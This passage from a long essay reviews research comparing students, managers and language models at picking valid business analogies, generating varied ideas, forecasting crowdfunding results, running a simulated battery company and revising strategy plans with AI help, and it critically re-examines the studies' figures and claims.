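| Radiation | Yes | 12 | 34 | 6 | 40 | 67% | 26% |
| Dolphin | Yes | 18 | 28 | 6 | 40 | 75% | 39% |

In the first row, 3 of the 48 students who had the factory problem and no hint used the radiation story, so recall is 3 ÷ 48, or 6%. Another 4 students used the radiation story on the training problem, where it doesn't fit, so precision is 3 ÷ 7, or 43%. For the dolphin story, 13 of 59 students used it where it fits and nobody used it where it doesn't, so recall is 22% and precision is 100%.

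The perfect score therefore comes from 13 students, and the 43% from 7. Combining the results for the two stories gives steadier figures. Without a hint, 16 of 20 uses were right, a precision of 80%. With a hint, 30 of 42 were right, or 71%. Picking a story at random would be right half the time, so the students could tell the stories apart, but not reliably.

The hint also made students more likely to use the wrong story. Of the 107 students without a hint, 4 did so (4%), compared with 12 of the 92 who had one (13%). These numbers are small, but the hint seems to have made students less careful even though it favoured neither story. A list of suggestions that each come with a fluent argument could have the same effect or a stronger one.

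Choosing the right story was also much easier than using it. Of the 46 students who got the factory problem with a hint, 12 used the radiation story, as they should have, but only 4 solved the problem. That is barely more than the 3 of 48 who solved it without a hint. At least 8 students chose the right story but failed to apply its mechanism to the factory. A manager in the drone example would make a similar mistake by correctly picking the jet-engine scheme but still expecting to make money on spare parts. The students' precision measures how well they chose between two stories. It is much weaker evidence of how well they can vet causes, which is the job the proposal would give people.

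The students did better on the training problem, where 12 of 59 found the survivorship bias without a hint and 17 of 46 with one. Sen and colleagues compare these results with a 1983 experiment in which 29% of participants solved the radiation problem without a hint and 50% with one. They suggest that having to choose between two stories may partly explain why their own students did worse. That may be so, but Gick and Holyoak's participants had three stories to choose from in 1980, and 11 of 12 succeeded with a hint. Those participants had memorised the stories, whereas the students only summarised them. The factory problem is also vague enough to have many sensible answers that don't involve splitting anything.

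### The models' results

Without a hint, all the models except Gemma almost never reported using the right story, so their recall was near zero. Gemma's recall was 100%. Precision was also near zero for most models, but a model could score zero without accepting a bad analogy. In the preprint, GPT-4 used neither story in any of its 30 runs without a hint. Its precision was therefore 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined, and Puranam and colleagues recorded it as zero.

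The model also didn't need the dolphin story to solve the training problem. In 14 of 15 runs without a hint, its answer contained the survivorship-bias schema, presumably because the topic is common in the text it learned from. (It solved the factory problem in only one of 15 runs.) The low recall in these runs therefore shows only that the model didn't connect its answer with the story, not that it failed to understand the problem.

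With a hint, recall rose to 100% for every model except Mistral, which stayed at zero. The three reasoning models solved between 60% and 100% of the problems, and Grok 3 mini solved all of them. Most ordinary models did worse, solving 10–50% of the factory problems and 20–80% of the training problems, although GPT-4 did about as well as the reasoning models. The students, with the same hint, solved 9% of the factory problems and 37% of the training problems.

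Precision also improved, most of all for the reasoning models, which rose from zero to as much as 90%. Sen and colleagues conclude that students were still generally at least as precise as these models, except Grok 3 mini. But they think the reasoning models were at a "sweet spot" because these models had full recall and much better precision than the ordinary models.

Sen and colleagues attribute the increase in analogies after a hint to a demand effect, a tendency of models to treat a prompt as an order to produce an analogy whether or not one fits. The preprint reports an extreme case in GPT-4, which used the right story in all 30 runs with a hint and the wrong story in 29. Its precision was 51%, about what anyone would get by using both stories every time. All 30 answers contained the correct schema, but almost all also included a wrong idea, with nothing to show which was right.

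The task may explain some of this. The instructions asked for as many solutions as possible, so it was reasonable to offer one from each story. Sen and colleagues also asked the models afterwards whether they had used either story, which is a somewhat leading question. But the students were asked for many solutions too, and only 13% of those with a hint used the wrong story, so the instructions can't explain the whole difference.

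Mistral's reported accuracy also seems inconsistent with its recall. Sen and colleagues report that it classified 80–100% of cases correctly with zero recall, which they explain as credit for rejecting stories that didn't fit. But each story fits half of the runs. A model that never uses the right story gets all of those wrong, so it cannot be right more than 50% of the time. Perhaps the count for models treated a story as the right one only when the answer contained its schema. If so, the models' precision and recall are not strictly comparable with the students'.

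### Wrong analogies and "one size does not fit all"

To see how analogies went wrong, Sen and colleagues read the answers given after a hint and picked out those that applied the dolphin story to the factory or the radiation story to the training programme. They found 84 such answers among the models' 256 and could classify 82 of them.

They sorted these into surface errors, which rest on a shared word or feature, and structural errors, which carry over the wrong pattern of cause and effect. Turning Dr Clarke's "targeted beams" into "targeted training programs" is a surface error. GPT-4 made another when it took the dolphins as a reason to look to the sea and proposed underwater drones to help with the factory's supplies. A structural error would be to argue that the factory has no real supply problem, and that its manager only thinks so because the drivers who complained were the ones who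 had been late. This argument copies the causal pattern of the dolphin story, but nothing in the factory problem supports it.

On the training problem, up to 80% of the errors made by students and most ordinary models were surface errors, compared with 10–50% on the factory problem. Among reasoning models, 50–100% of the errors were structural. These percentages rest on very little data, since the eight models made 82 errors across the two problems, or about five per model on each problem. The pattern is still plausible, because a model that works through a causal argument before answering should be less likely to be misled by a shared word and more likely to produce a coherent but wrong argument.

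One such argument recurred among the reasoning models. It was that a company should split one training programme into a different version for each department, just as Dr Clarke splits one strong beam into several weaker ones. The lesson drawn was that one size does not fit all. Sen and colleagues count this as a structural error because the schema for the training problem is survivorship bias.

The flaw is that the models' answers included the splitting of the beam but not the convergence that makes the treatment work. Each weak beam is harmless to the tissue it passes through, and the beams destroy the tumour because they meet there. Courses for separate departments don't converge on anything, and no combined effect depends on their being separate.

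The conclusion may still be good advice. In the problem, the pilot taught marketing staff a method "and its application for marketing", and the company then imposed it on everybody. Other departments may have had little use for it, which is a sensible explanation alongside the survivorship bias. A manager who read this answer could easily accept a faulty analogy because its conclusion sounded right, or reject a useful idea because the analogy was bad. Sen and colleagues acknowledge that real analogies vary in how appropriate they are, and that they marked them as simply right or wrong to keep the experiment manageable.

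### From the preprint to the published study

The preprint appeared in May 2025 and covers only one AI model, GPT-4, which was run 60 times in the version available in September 2024. It contains the original proposal, which was to combine "AI's breadth of suggestion with human judgment's ability to vet causal validity". The results seemed to fit this proposal. GPT-4 used nearly every analogy it was offered and was mostly misled by surface features, while students used few, and when they made mistakes, these tended to be about causal structure.

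By the time the journal version came out in February 2026, the reasoning models had closed much of the gap in precision, which weakens the reason for having a person check the analogies. However, their remaining errors were more often structural, and people may find these harder to catch. A person needs some causal insight to see what is wrong with the argument about departments, but not much to reject underwater drones.

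The shift from surface to structural errors is less certain than the gain in precision, because the researchers did not classify errors consistently. The preprint quotes an answer in which GPT-4 compares "a one-size-fits-all approach" to radiation with a blanket training programme, and classifies it as a surface error. The published study classifies much the same argument by reasoning models as a structural error. A student in the preprint compared the training programme to a strong beam that cures one part of the body and damages the rest. This idea is close to GPT-4's, but the preprint classifies it as a structural error. Some of the contrast between people and models, and between older and newer models, may come from how the researchers classified borderline answers.

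The newer models in the study, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Grok 3 mini and o3-mini, were all small, inexpensive versions, so they were not the best of their time either. The most capable model involved was probably GPT-5, which marked the answers. Sen and colleagues call their results a snapshot and leave open whether models will overtake people at matching. The rise in precision suggests that they could, as do results on other material. In *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (2025), for example, the larger versions of GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 matched or beat people at understanding analogies between stories when prompted to generate their own hints.

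### Whether the results support dividing the work

Sen and colleagues infer from these results that models should find the analogies and people should choose among them. The experiment gives little support to the first part, because no model had to find an analogy. Every model had just read two stories and, in the runs where recall was high, had also been told that one of them could help. Recall of 100% therefore means that the models used a story they had just been given. The preprint's claim that models retrieve "a far wider range" of sources than people may well be true, but an experiment with two stories can't show it.

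The second half of the inference has a different weakness. The students who got a hint were already in roughly the position the proposal would create. They had a complete list of candidates that included the right story, and they knew something on it could help. Two-thirds of them still didn't use the right story. Some may have forgotten it or preferred their own ideas, but failure to find a source can't explain many of these misses, since they had seen it minutes earlier. Offering these students both stories would have told them nothing new, though GPT-4's explanation of how each story applied might have helped them see the connection.

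We can compare the two kinds of error by counting how often each group used a story that fits and how often it used one that doesn't.

| With a hint | Used the right story | Used the wrong story | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 30 of 92 (33%) | 12 of 92 (13%) | 71% |
| GPT-4, preprint | 30 of 30 (100%) | 29 of 30 (97%) | 51% |
| Reasoning model at 90% precision | 100% | about 11% | 90% |

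The figure of about 11%, the share of cases in which a model uses the wrong story, is calculated from a precision of 90%. The calculation assumes that each story fits half the cases, that the model always uses the right story as well, and that the models' answers were counted in the same way as the students'. The figures for Mistral cast some doubt on the last assumption.

The case for a human filter is reasonable when the alternative is GPT-4. Suppose again that a firm gains 1 point from a valid analogy and loses *c* points from a false one. A firm that acts on both stories every time, as GPT-4 nearly did, earns 1 − *c* per problem, and a firm that relies on the students earns 0.33 − 0.13*c*. The students do better once *c* exceeds about 0.77, because the harm from the false analogies they avoid then outweighs the benefit of the valid ones they miss. A reasoning model at 90% precision earns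 1 − 0.11*c*, which beats the students at any value of *c* because the model uses the right story three times as often and the wrong one slightly less often. On these figures, a firm with such a model would gain nothing by having the students choose the analogies instead.

That comparison puts people at a disadvantage in one respect, because the participants were novices. Experienced executives know more about how businesses work and might see at once why a mechanism would fail. But they also have favourite analogies from their own careers, which could make them worse at judging a list that included one. Sen and colleagues call for the experiment to be repeated with senior executives. Until that happens, managers' precision at this task is unknown.

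Because the students and the models worked separately, none of these figures measure how people treat a model's suggestions. The only students known to have used a model's answers were the two whom Sen and colleagues removed for doing so. Other trials pair managers with AI, and it would be quite easy to extend this experiment in the same way. Researchers could show some students the reasoning models' answers, including the argument for separate departmental courses, and count how many accepted the wrong analogy. They would then compare that rate with the 13% of students who used the wrong story when given only a hint.

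## Do models supply variety, and can they judge causes themselves?

The list-and-check proposal assumes that models offer a wide range of ideas and that people are better at judging causes than models are. The experiment by Sen and colleagues left both assumptions largely untested. Other researchers have tested them more directly, using everyday tasks for variety and business tasks for judgment.

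### Long lists and wide lists

A list can be long without being varied. Suppose the drone maker from the earlier example asks a model for 20 analogies and gets razors, printers, coffee capsules, games consoles and 16 other businesses that sell a cheap durable product and profit from the refills. All 20 share one mechanism, and the same objection rules them all out, because the drone maker would be paying for the refills itself.

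Repetition makes a list less useful even when the suggestions are good. In the earlier calculation, at least one of four valid analogies was almost certain to pass the manager's check because each had an independent chance of passing. If all four depend on the same mechanism, and the manager either sees why it works or doesn't, the chance that at least one passes falls to 80%, barely above the 76% for a manager working alone.

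Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*, measured the spread of human and AI ideas while keeping their length or number about equal. They collected people's answers to three tasks and gave the same tasks to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The first was to write a college admissions essay, and the human essays all dated from 2022 or earlier, before ChatGPT. The second was to list unusual uses for a brick or a knife, and each AI list had exactly as many uses as the human list it was paired with. The third was to advise Becky, a student who needs her roommate's share of the rent but whose roommate steals food from the pizzeria where they both work.

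Moon and colleagues used a measure called EDGE to score how far each answer lies outside the groups that answers usually form. They first turned each sentence or use into an embedding, so that similar meanings lie close together. One method then finds the dense clusters and scores how isolated each point is from them. Grinding up a brick to make dye scores high because most uses for a brick involve building something or weighing something down. A second method gives each point a membership between 0 and 1 in every cluster and subtracts the highest of these from 1, so an idea whose highest membership is 0.4 scores 0.6. Playing "extreme Jenga" with bricks scores high on this method because it falls between the usual groups. The researchers calculated both scores with three embedding models, put the six results on a common scale and averaged them.

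The researchers repeatedly drew 120 human and 120 AI answers, pooled them and compared the two groups' averages. People scored higher by 0.99 on the essays, 1.30 on the unusual uses and 1.14 on the advice. These gaps are large because the averages of two equal-sized groups can differ by at most 2 on this scale.

Moon and colleagues tested whether the extra human ideas were simply bad ones. They compared each human answer with AI answers alone and gave it a score, called EDGE, for how far it reached into regions that the AI rarely covered. Answers with higher scores were not meaningfully worse on any of nine outcomes. An increase of one standard deviation in EDGE went with essays that scored 0.33 standard deviations higher for creativity, and with advice that human raters judged 0.20 standard deviations more original. The quality of the advice hardly changed (0.02), nor did the originality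 of the unusual uses (0.03). Quality matters more than originality to a firm, and the ideas that AI tends to miss were about as good as the rest, so a list without them leaves out usable options.

People who read an AI's list may not notice that anything is missing. Human answers that widened the range also earned higher scores from an automatic creativity rater, with slopes between 0.45 and 0.67. For AI answers, the slopes were 0.05, 0.11 and −0.11. An AI suggestion can therefore look creative without adding to the range. Moon and colleagues connect this to their earlier finding that AI-written essays got high ratings by varying their wording while repeating a small set of ideas.

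However, EDGE misses some of what a strategist needs, because it measures distance in meaning, which is closer to surface similarity than to structural similarity. It would probably place cement and wheelchair transport far apart, although they share the mechanism that made the comparison useful, and do the same with razors and games consoles, although they share the refill model. A list of analogies could therefore score as varied on EDGE and still repeat one mechanism 20 times.

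The comparison is also between hundreds of people and one model, but a firm has only a few managers, and their ideas may cluster around the industries they know. A model's list can be less varied than the combined ideas of 240 strangers and still include many ideas that one manager would have missed.

### Many users and many models

The loss of variety is easier to see across many users. Moon and colleagues cite studies going back to 2024 in which work produced by AI or with its help covered a narrower range than people's own work. These include Doshi and Hauser's study of creative writing and one by Boussioux and colleagues on business innovation. The individual ideas were often good. Allen and McDonald (2026) report in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* that judges in the Boussioux study rated the AI's business ideas above the human ones.

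Convergence is especially harmful in strategy because a move's value often depends on rivals not making it. If three drone makers ask the same model how to charge for their drones, and all three adopt power by the hour, each may have picked a sound analogy, but they may still end up in a price war over flying hours. Some second-hand evidence suggests that models give similar strategic advice. The Profit Elevator's *The Wrong Question*, a newsletter article, describes a *Harvard Business Review* test with more than 15,000 trials, in which all the leading models gave the same type of fashionable answer.

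Using several models did little to increase variety in the one task where Moon and colleagues tried it. They pooled lists of ten uses for a brick from 66 different models and compared them with people's lists. The gap in variety was 1.51, compared with 1.23 when GPT-5-mini alone listed uses for a brick. The sample sizes differed, so these figures don't show that adding models widened the gap, but it clearly didn't close. The models seem to have learned much the same patterns.

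Moon and colleagues also studied people who worked with GPT-4 to think of uses for a fork. Unaided people's ideas were still more varied, though the gap was only 0.39, so having a person in the pair did not restore all the variety. The small gap doesn't establish that the people widened the model's range, because this test used a different object and an older model, and it did not measure GPT-4 working alone on the fork. The two groups of people were also recruited in separate rounds.

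Another option is to raise the model's temperature, a setting that makes it choose less likely words more often. This tends to make the text less coherent, and most users never see the setting. Moon and colleagues cite work in which changes to prompts or training appear more promising, but they did not test such changes themselves. For analogies, a sensible prompt to try would ask for one example of each causal mechanism instead of 20 examples of any kind. Managers may also supply ideas of the kind that models leave out if they write down their own before seeing the model's list.

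### Why common ideas come first

In *Mean Articulation Machines*, written for the same journal issue as the analogy experiment, McBride offers an explanation for this narrowness. A language model learns to predict the next token, and it gives higher probability to whatever followed most often in its training text. When it writes, it mostly picks from the likely continuations. On this account, it is therefore very good at expressing the average of what people have already written on a subject.

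McBride draws on tests that McCoy and colleagues published in 2023. Models could apply a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet, which is common in training text, but failed with shifts of 2 or 8 places, even though the task is otherwise the same. They also recalled the birthdays of very famous people 99% of the time, but those of rarely mentioned people only about 23% of the time. These results are old, and current models may not fail on the same tasks, but they show that how often something appears in training text can matter more than how difficult it is.

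McBride says models are good at analogy, because it reapplies a known pattern, and bad at causal reasoning. The proposal divides the work in a similar way. But the argument about frequency also counts against relying on the model for analogies. If the model lists the most frequently discussed cases first, it will start with Apple, Netflix and Gillette, which an educated manager would probably have thought of anyway. The Mexican cement company would come much later, if at all.

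The main example in *Mean Articulation Machines* is the iPhone. In 2006, the phone industry assumed that a good smartphone needed a keyboard or stylus, a removable battery, a lightweight operating system, a plastic screen and a 3G connection. Apple went against all five assumptions. McBride argues that a language model trained on the text of 2006 would have proposed an improved BlackBerry. This is a thought experiment, and one of its steps is doubtful. People can express a rare idea in common words, so the frequency of the words doesn't directly imply a low probability for the idea.

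McBride goes further and concludes that language models, as currently designed, will never make scientific or strategic breakthroughs. This claim, like Felin and Holweg's broadest one, is too strong, because AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics. The more modest claim that a plain request tends to produce common ideas fits the measurements by Moon and colleagues.

McBride argues that a user who tells the model to reject the conventional view must first know which beliefs to reject. This is a good objection to relying on a single prompt, but a weaker one to asking for many designs. Someone who had written down the five beliefs about phones could ask the model for a design for each combination of keeping and rejecting them. One of the resulting 2⁵ = 32 designs would have the iPhone's main features, but recognising it among the other 31 would be difficult and require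 judgment.

### Agreement with experts

According to McBride, models do well when a causal relation is common or explicitly stated in the text, and much worse when they have to work out what an intervention would do or what would have happened otherwise. This view is based on benchmarks from 2020 to 2025. McBride also reports gaps of 20–30% between models and people on related tests of deduction, but these deserve little weight because some of the models listed, such as "GPT-4.2", do not appear to match any public release. Tests on business questions with identifiable models are more useful here.

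Early studies tested whether a model agreed with experts. Allen and McDonald summarise a 2024 study by Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, in which GPT-3.5's ratings of start-up strategies correlated at 0.52 with those of expert judges. Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*. They took 60 business models written by AI and 60 from a competition, and asked several language models which of two business models was more likely to succeed.

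Single answers from the models were unreliable. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Promise and Pitfalls of AI in Strategic Decision-Making* reports how often a model chose the same option after the two options swapped places. GPT-4 Turbo did so in 80.9% of cases at its best, Claude 2 in 42.2% with a basic prompt, and GPT-3.5 in 29.9% on the second set of business models. Tossing a coin would give the same winner half the time, so a manager who asked GPT-3.5 only once would have received an answer that depended mostly on the order of the options.

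Doshi and colleagues then combined many answers across models, prompts and assigned roles, such as founder or investor. The combined ratings had a correlation of about 0.67 with the experts' in both sets. The top-rated business model matched the experts' choice in 5 of 10 industries in the first set and 4 of 10 in the second. Most of the improvement came from combining more answers, and a smaller part came from mixing models and roles. Combining answers helps judgment more than variety, because averaging cancels random errors and the effect of position, whereas pooling lists cannot add an idea that none of the models produced. But averaging doesn't remove a mistake that all the models share.

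None of this tells us whether the experts were right. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, note that high agreement may only reflect biases that the model and the experts have in common. Some arithmetic shows how little agreement establishes. Suppose a model's ratings have a correlation of *a* = 0.67 with the experts', and the experts' ratings have a correlation of *b* = 0.45 with what later happens. The model's own correlation with what happens must then lie between

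*ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)) and *ab* + √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)),

which is anywhere from −0.36 to 0.96. The model could be much better than the experts or worse than useless. The value of 0.45 is a generous one for *b*, since it is what the best of three investors achieved when Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde compared people's predictions with real outcomes.

### Predictions before the outcome

For that comparison, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde used 30 technology projects on Kickstarter, a website where the public pledges money towards new products. The projects had launched after the models' training ended and were still raising funds, so neither the models nor the people could have had the results. The models and the people all worked from anonymous summaries of about 500 words. Each model compared every project with every other in both orders (30 × 29 = 870 comparisons) and predicted which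 of the two would raise more. A group of 346 people with management experience shared the same comparisons, making about three each. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on camera and without technology. The researchers posted the predictions publicly before the results came in.

| | Rank correlation with funds raised | Pairs in the right order | Value of top five picks |
|---|---|---|---|
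| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |

The last column divides the money raised by an evaluator's five favourites by the money raised by the five projects that actually did best. Picking at random would give 18.9%. (The text of the paper elsewhere puts the best investor's share of correctly ordered pairs at about 60%, but its detailed results give 67%.)

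Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, and most of OpenAI's GPT-5 models were close behind, with correlations between 0.67 and 0.71. In a second round with 26 other projects and no human participants, correlations were somewhat lower, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and the GPT-5 models were again among the strongest. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that people are naturally better judges of business ideas.

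The managers' correlation understates how well they did, however. Together they were poor at ranking the mediocre projects but very good at spotting the few that raised large sums, and that skill matters more to a firm that will make only one large commitment. Their 85% put them in the same group as the leading models. The gap between Gemini and the best investor could also be partly luck (*p* = 0.063). GPT-5 wrote the summaries that everyone read, and they had no images, which may have suited the models better than the people.

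The bigger limitation is that a forecast doesn't require causal judgment. Predicting which project will raise more money is a level 1 task on the causal ladder described earlier. A model may have learned that certain products and kinds of team tend to attract backers without being able to predict what would happen if a team changed its price. The models wrote an analysis before each choice, but Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde scored only the choices. The proposal needs somebody to judge whether a mechanism from one business would work in another, and a good forecaster of crowdfunding might not be able to do that.

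### Running a battery company

Allen and McDonald's test comes closer to testing causal judgment, because the model's earlier decisions affect its later results. They used Back Bay Battery, a simulation popular in business schools, in which the player manages a battery company for eight simulated years and sets prices, sales forecasts and research spending each year. About 80% of revenue comes from an established type of battery, whose sales will fall around the fourth year. The rest comes from supercapacitors, a new technology that needs several years of steady investment before it brings in much money. A player who ignores supercapacitors ends up with a shrinking business, and one who spends too much on them too early runs out of cash. A player who loses money three years in a row, or whose sales fall far short of forecast, is fired.

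A model trained on text about the game might recall how to win it. To prevent this, Allen and McDonald rewrote the introduction and changed the names. Supercapacitors, for example, became "Quantum Storage Cells". They checked the disguise by asking six models how to win. Four gave detailed answers that matched published teaching materials when the question used the game's real name, but none gave useful advice when it used the new name.

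The score gives equal weight to total profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from the new technology, each scaled from the worst run to the best. Allen and McDonald compared the models with the first attempts of 249 MBA students. Early models such as GPT-3.5 did much worse than the students. Models from late 2024 and early 2025 did better than the average student, with OpenAI's o3-mini in first place, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The trend then reversed, and GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 all fell below the student average. Allen and McDonald ran the last two in December 2025.

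The newer models made good profits from the old batteries and neglected the new ones. In one run, GPT-5 stopped all research on the new technology because of "long lead times and poor fit with current market requirements". Both reasons were true but did not justify stopping, since the investment pays off only after a delay. A model that vetted analogies in this way might reject a good one because its benefits would take time.

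It is less clear that the newer models had become worse at strategy, because nobody had told them whether to aim for profit or growth. A player with the best profit but the lowest marks on the other two measures would score only 0.33, so a firm that cared mainly about profit might have been happy with GPT-5. To check this, Allen and McDonald repeated the test with instructions that stressed the new technology. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved slightly, but still did worse than the lighter models had without those instructions. With the same instructions, o3-mini spent so heavily on the new technology that it lost the job much sooner. A difference in goals therefore explains some of the newer models' low scores, but probably not all.

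The comparison with students has its own problems. The students were taking an innovation course that covered this dilemma, so they had a good idea of what to look for. They also played outside class, and some later students may have used AI despite instructions not to. Allen and McDonald treat the student average as a rough guide and rely mainly on the comparison between models.

### What changes with the generation of model

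Newer models have not solved the problem of variety. The gap in variety between people and AI remained with 66 models, and Moon and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Patel and colleagues in which more recent models appeared to converge more. Waiting for the next release may not help, so a firm that wants a more varied list probably has to get it from people or better prompts.

Models differ greatly in how well they judge. GPT-3.5 could hardly compare two business plans without being swayed by the order in which they were presented, while Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked Kickstarter projects better than trained investors did. With a hint, the reasoning models in the analogy experiment were also far more precise than most of the non-reasoning models. So of the proposal's two halves, the claim that people judge causes better is the one that depends on the model generation, and anyone who makes it should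 say which model they mean. All the models tested are now about a year old or older, and stronger ones have replaced them.

The changes have not all been improvements, and they differ between tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on the Kickstarter task but scored below the average student in the battery simulation. Claude Sonnet 4 was among the best in the simulation, while Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 ranked near the bottom of the models on Kickstarter. General ability does not reliably predict performance on these tasks. Models with higher scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level reasoning, tended to make better Kickstarter forecasts. In the simulation, higher scores on a test of graduate-level science were associated with better results up to early 2025 and worse results after that.

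A firm therefore can't settle the question by looking up which model is the most capable. It would learn more from a test that combined the strengths of these studies. Researchers could collect analogies that firms are using for decisions now, ask managers and current models which causal links will hold, and record their answers before anyone knows the outcomes. For the drone maker, they could ask whether owning the drones leads it to build ones that break down less often. The test might take a few years, but it would compare causal judgments with what happened rather than with another person's opinion.

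## Trials in which managers worked with AI

Most of the studies so far measured people and models separately. Three randomised experiments gave some participants AI help with a strategic problem and left others to work unaided. They show how access to a chatbot affected participants' plans, confidence and judgment. None included a group in which the AI worked alone, so they can show augmentation but not complementarity, which requires the pair to outperform both the AI alone and the person alone. None had participants screen a list of analogies either.

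### The Aristotle trial

Aristotle is an AI system for strategy that Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) built at Bocconi University in Milan and describe in *Beyond Black Boxes*. It follows the theory-based view of strategy, which Felin helped develop. On this view, a manager starts with a causal theory of how a venture would create value and then tests it. The full system has ten specialised assistants, including one that checks theories for logical consistency and one that tests their assumptions.

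The trial used a cut-down version with three assistants. According to Camuffo and colleagues' appendix, the first sorts the user's messages. It sends any request to create or improve a theory to a "brainstormer", which picks three to five variables that affect the chance of success, links them causally and writes the result as a narrative. Everything else goes to a "coach", which explains theory-based strategy but offers no guidance unless the user asks. This version could write causal arguments but had no assistant for checking them, so the manager had to check them.

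The researchers ran the trial in December 2024 on Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. They started with 1,349 people and kept 976 after removing those who failed comprehension checks, contradicted themselves or submitted spam. The remaining participants averaged four years of managerial experience. All watched a three-minute video on theory-based strategy. They then wrote at least 250 words on how to build a profitable tech start-up that would halve restaurant food waste within five years, and estimated its chance of success.

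In the second stage they revised their plans. A group of 328 did so alone, 322 could chat with GPT-4o, and 326 could chat with the three-assistant system, which also ran on GPT-4o. Both chat windows carried the name Aristotle, so that participants would expect the same of each. (Below, "Aristotle" means only the three-assistant system.)

Two experts in strategy rated the plans from 1 to 5 and estimated their chances of success, without knowing which group or stage a plan came from. They divided the 1,952 texts between them, so each plan got only one expert's score, and the two versions of a person's plan may have gone to different experts. This shouldn't favour any group, but it adds noise, because a plan can seem to improve only because a more lenient expert rated the second version. Two AI models also scored every plan, but their combined quality ratings agreed with the experts' only slightly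 more often than expected by chance (a kappa of 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

| Before → after revision | Alone | GPT-4o | Aristotle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-rated quality (1–5) | 2.57 → 2.74 | 2.60 → 3.04 | 2.70 → 2.83 |
| Participants' estimate of success (%) | 63.2 → 68.4 | 63.8 → 71.5 | 62.8 → 71.7 |
| Experts' estimate of success (%) | 35.7 → 40.3 | 36.9 → 48.3 | 38.7 → 42.7 |
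| Gap between the two estimates | 27.5 → 28.1 | 26.9 → 23.2 | 24.1 → 29.0 |

After adjustment for differences between the groups, GPT-4o raised quality by 0.26 points more than working alone did (*p* = 0.006), a modest gain of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Aristotle's effect on quality was close to zero (−0.03), yet it raised people's estimates of success by 3.3 points, compared with 1.7 for GPT-4o.

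The last row of the table, which subtracts the experts' estimates from the participants', is perhaps the most useful one. Everybody was far more optimistic than the experts from the start. With GPT-4o the gap narrowed by almost 4 points, because the plans improved by more than the hopes did. With Aristotle it widened by about 5. Camuffo and colleagues write that AI "systematically amplifies" overconfidence, but on this measure only Aristotle did. (The experts' estimates are opinions too, and nobody built any of these start-ups.)

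One explanation is that a neat causal story makes a plan feel more likely to work without making it better. That would be a problem for the list-and-check proposal, which relies on managers using the causal explanation to decide which suggestions to reject. But the experts' criteria may also have counted against Aristotle. The experts rated novelty, feasibility, environmental impact, financial impact and overall quality, but not whether the causal links would hold, so a plan could become causally clearer without scoring higher. For the same reason, GPT-4o's gain doesn't show that people became better at checking causal links.

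Camuffo and colleagues also deliberately made a benefit hard to detect by using a fairly simple problem, online participants and a minimal system, so the average result is weak evidence about the ten-assistant version. The gain from GPT-4o is somewhat uncertain too. In a different abstract of the paper, in Bocconi's repository, Camuffo and colleagues state that neither kind of AI improved quality. That abstract covers the same number of managers and presumably comes from an earlier draft, so the result may have changed with the analysis.

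### Experienced managers and PhD holders

Camuffo and colleagues then looked at participants with at least ten years of managerial experience (184) and those with doctorates (113). The figures below are effects relative to working alone, and an asterisk marks those with *p* below 0.05.

| Group and system | Expert-rated quality (1–5) | Own estimate of success (points) | Confidence in own theory (1–7) |
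|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, GPT-4o | +0.26* | +1.7 | +0.21* |
| Everyone, Aristotle | −0.03 | +3.3* | +0.23* |
| Experienced, GPT-4o | +0.20 | +0.8 | +0.23 |
| Experienced, Aristotle | +0.42* | +4.0 | +0.39* |
| PhD, GPT-4o | +0.55 | +4.7* | +0.12 |
| PhD, Aristotle | +0.16 | +8.4* | −0.06 |

Experienced managers are the only group in which Aristotle clearly raised quality. Among the 792 people with less experience, its effect was −0.13. The two groups' effects differ by 0.55, with a standard error of about 0.23, so the difference is probably not due to chance. But the subgroup tables contain 64 estimated effects (four subgroups, two systems and eight outcomes), and about three would reach *p* < 0.05 by chance alone. The experienced managers' gain barely met that threshold (*p* = 0.046), and it comes from comparing just 57 people who had Aristotle with 59 who worked alone. The gain is also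 too uncertain to show that Aristotle works better for experienced managers than plain GPT-4o.

If the gain is real, people who know how businesses work were able to keep the sound parts of a machine's causal argument, while people with less experience were not. That would support part of the proposal.

*Beyond Black Boxes* also states in its abstract that experienced managers improved "without confidence inflation", but the table doesn't support this. With Aristotle, their confidence in their theories rose by 0.39 points (*p* = 0.012), more than the average participant's, and their estimates of success rose by 4 points (*p* = 0.067). Their automation bias didn't rise significantly, but that was measured by a questionnaire about relying on AI, which is different from confidence in one's own plan.

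On a more charitable reading, confidence is inflated only if it rises more than quality does. The experts' estimates of success for these managers' plans also rose, by 5.2 points, although this could easily be chance (*p* = 0.20). But on that reading, the finding is that confidence and quality rose together, so a firm could not use a manager's steady confidence as a sign that the checking had worked.

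On a second confidence question, reported in the appendix, confidence fell by 0.28 points among experienced managers who worked with Aristotle and by 0.03 among those who worked alone. The difference is not significant. This result fits the claim better, but the published table of effects uses a different measure.

PhD holders showed nearly the reverse pattern. Aristotle raised their estimates of success by 8.4 points, the largest such increase in the trial, but did not significantly improve quality. Camuffo and colleagues suggest an "expertise trap", in which sophisticated users become more confident without finding better solutions. However, the PhD holders' confidence in their theories did not rise, so whether they became overconfident depends on which measure is used. Only 36 of them had Aristotle, and the plausible range for its effect on quality, about −0.3 to +0.6, easily includes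 a gain as large as the experienced managers'.

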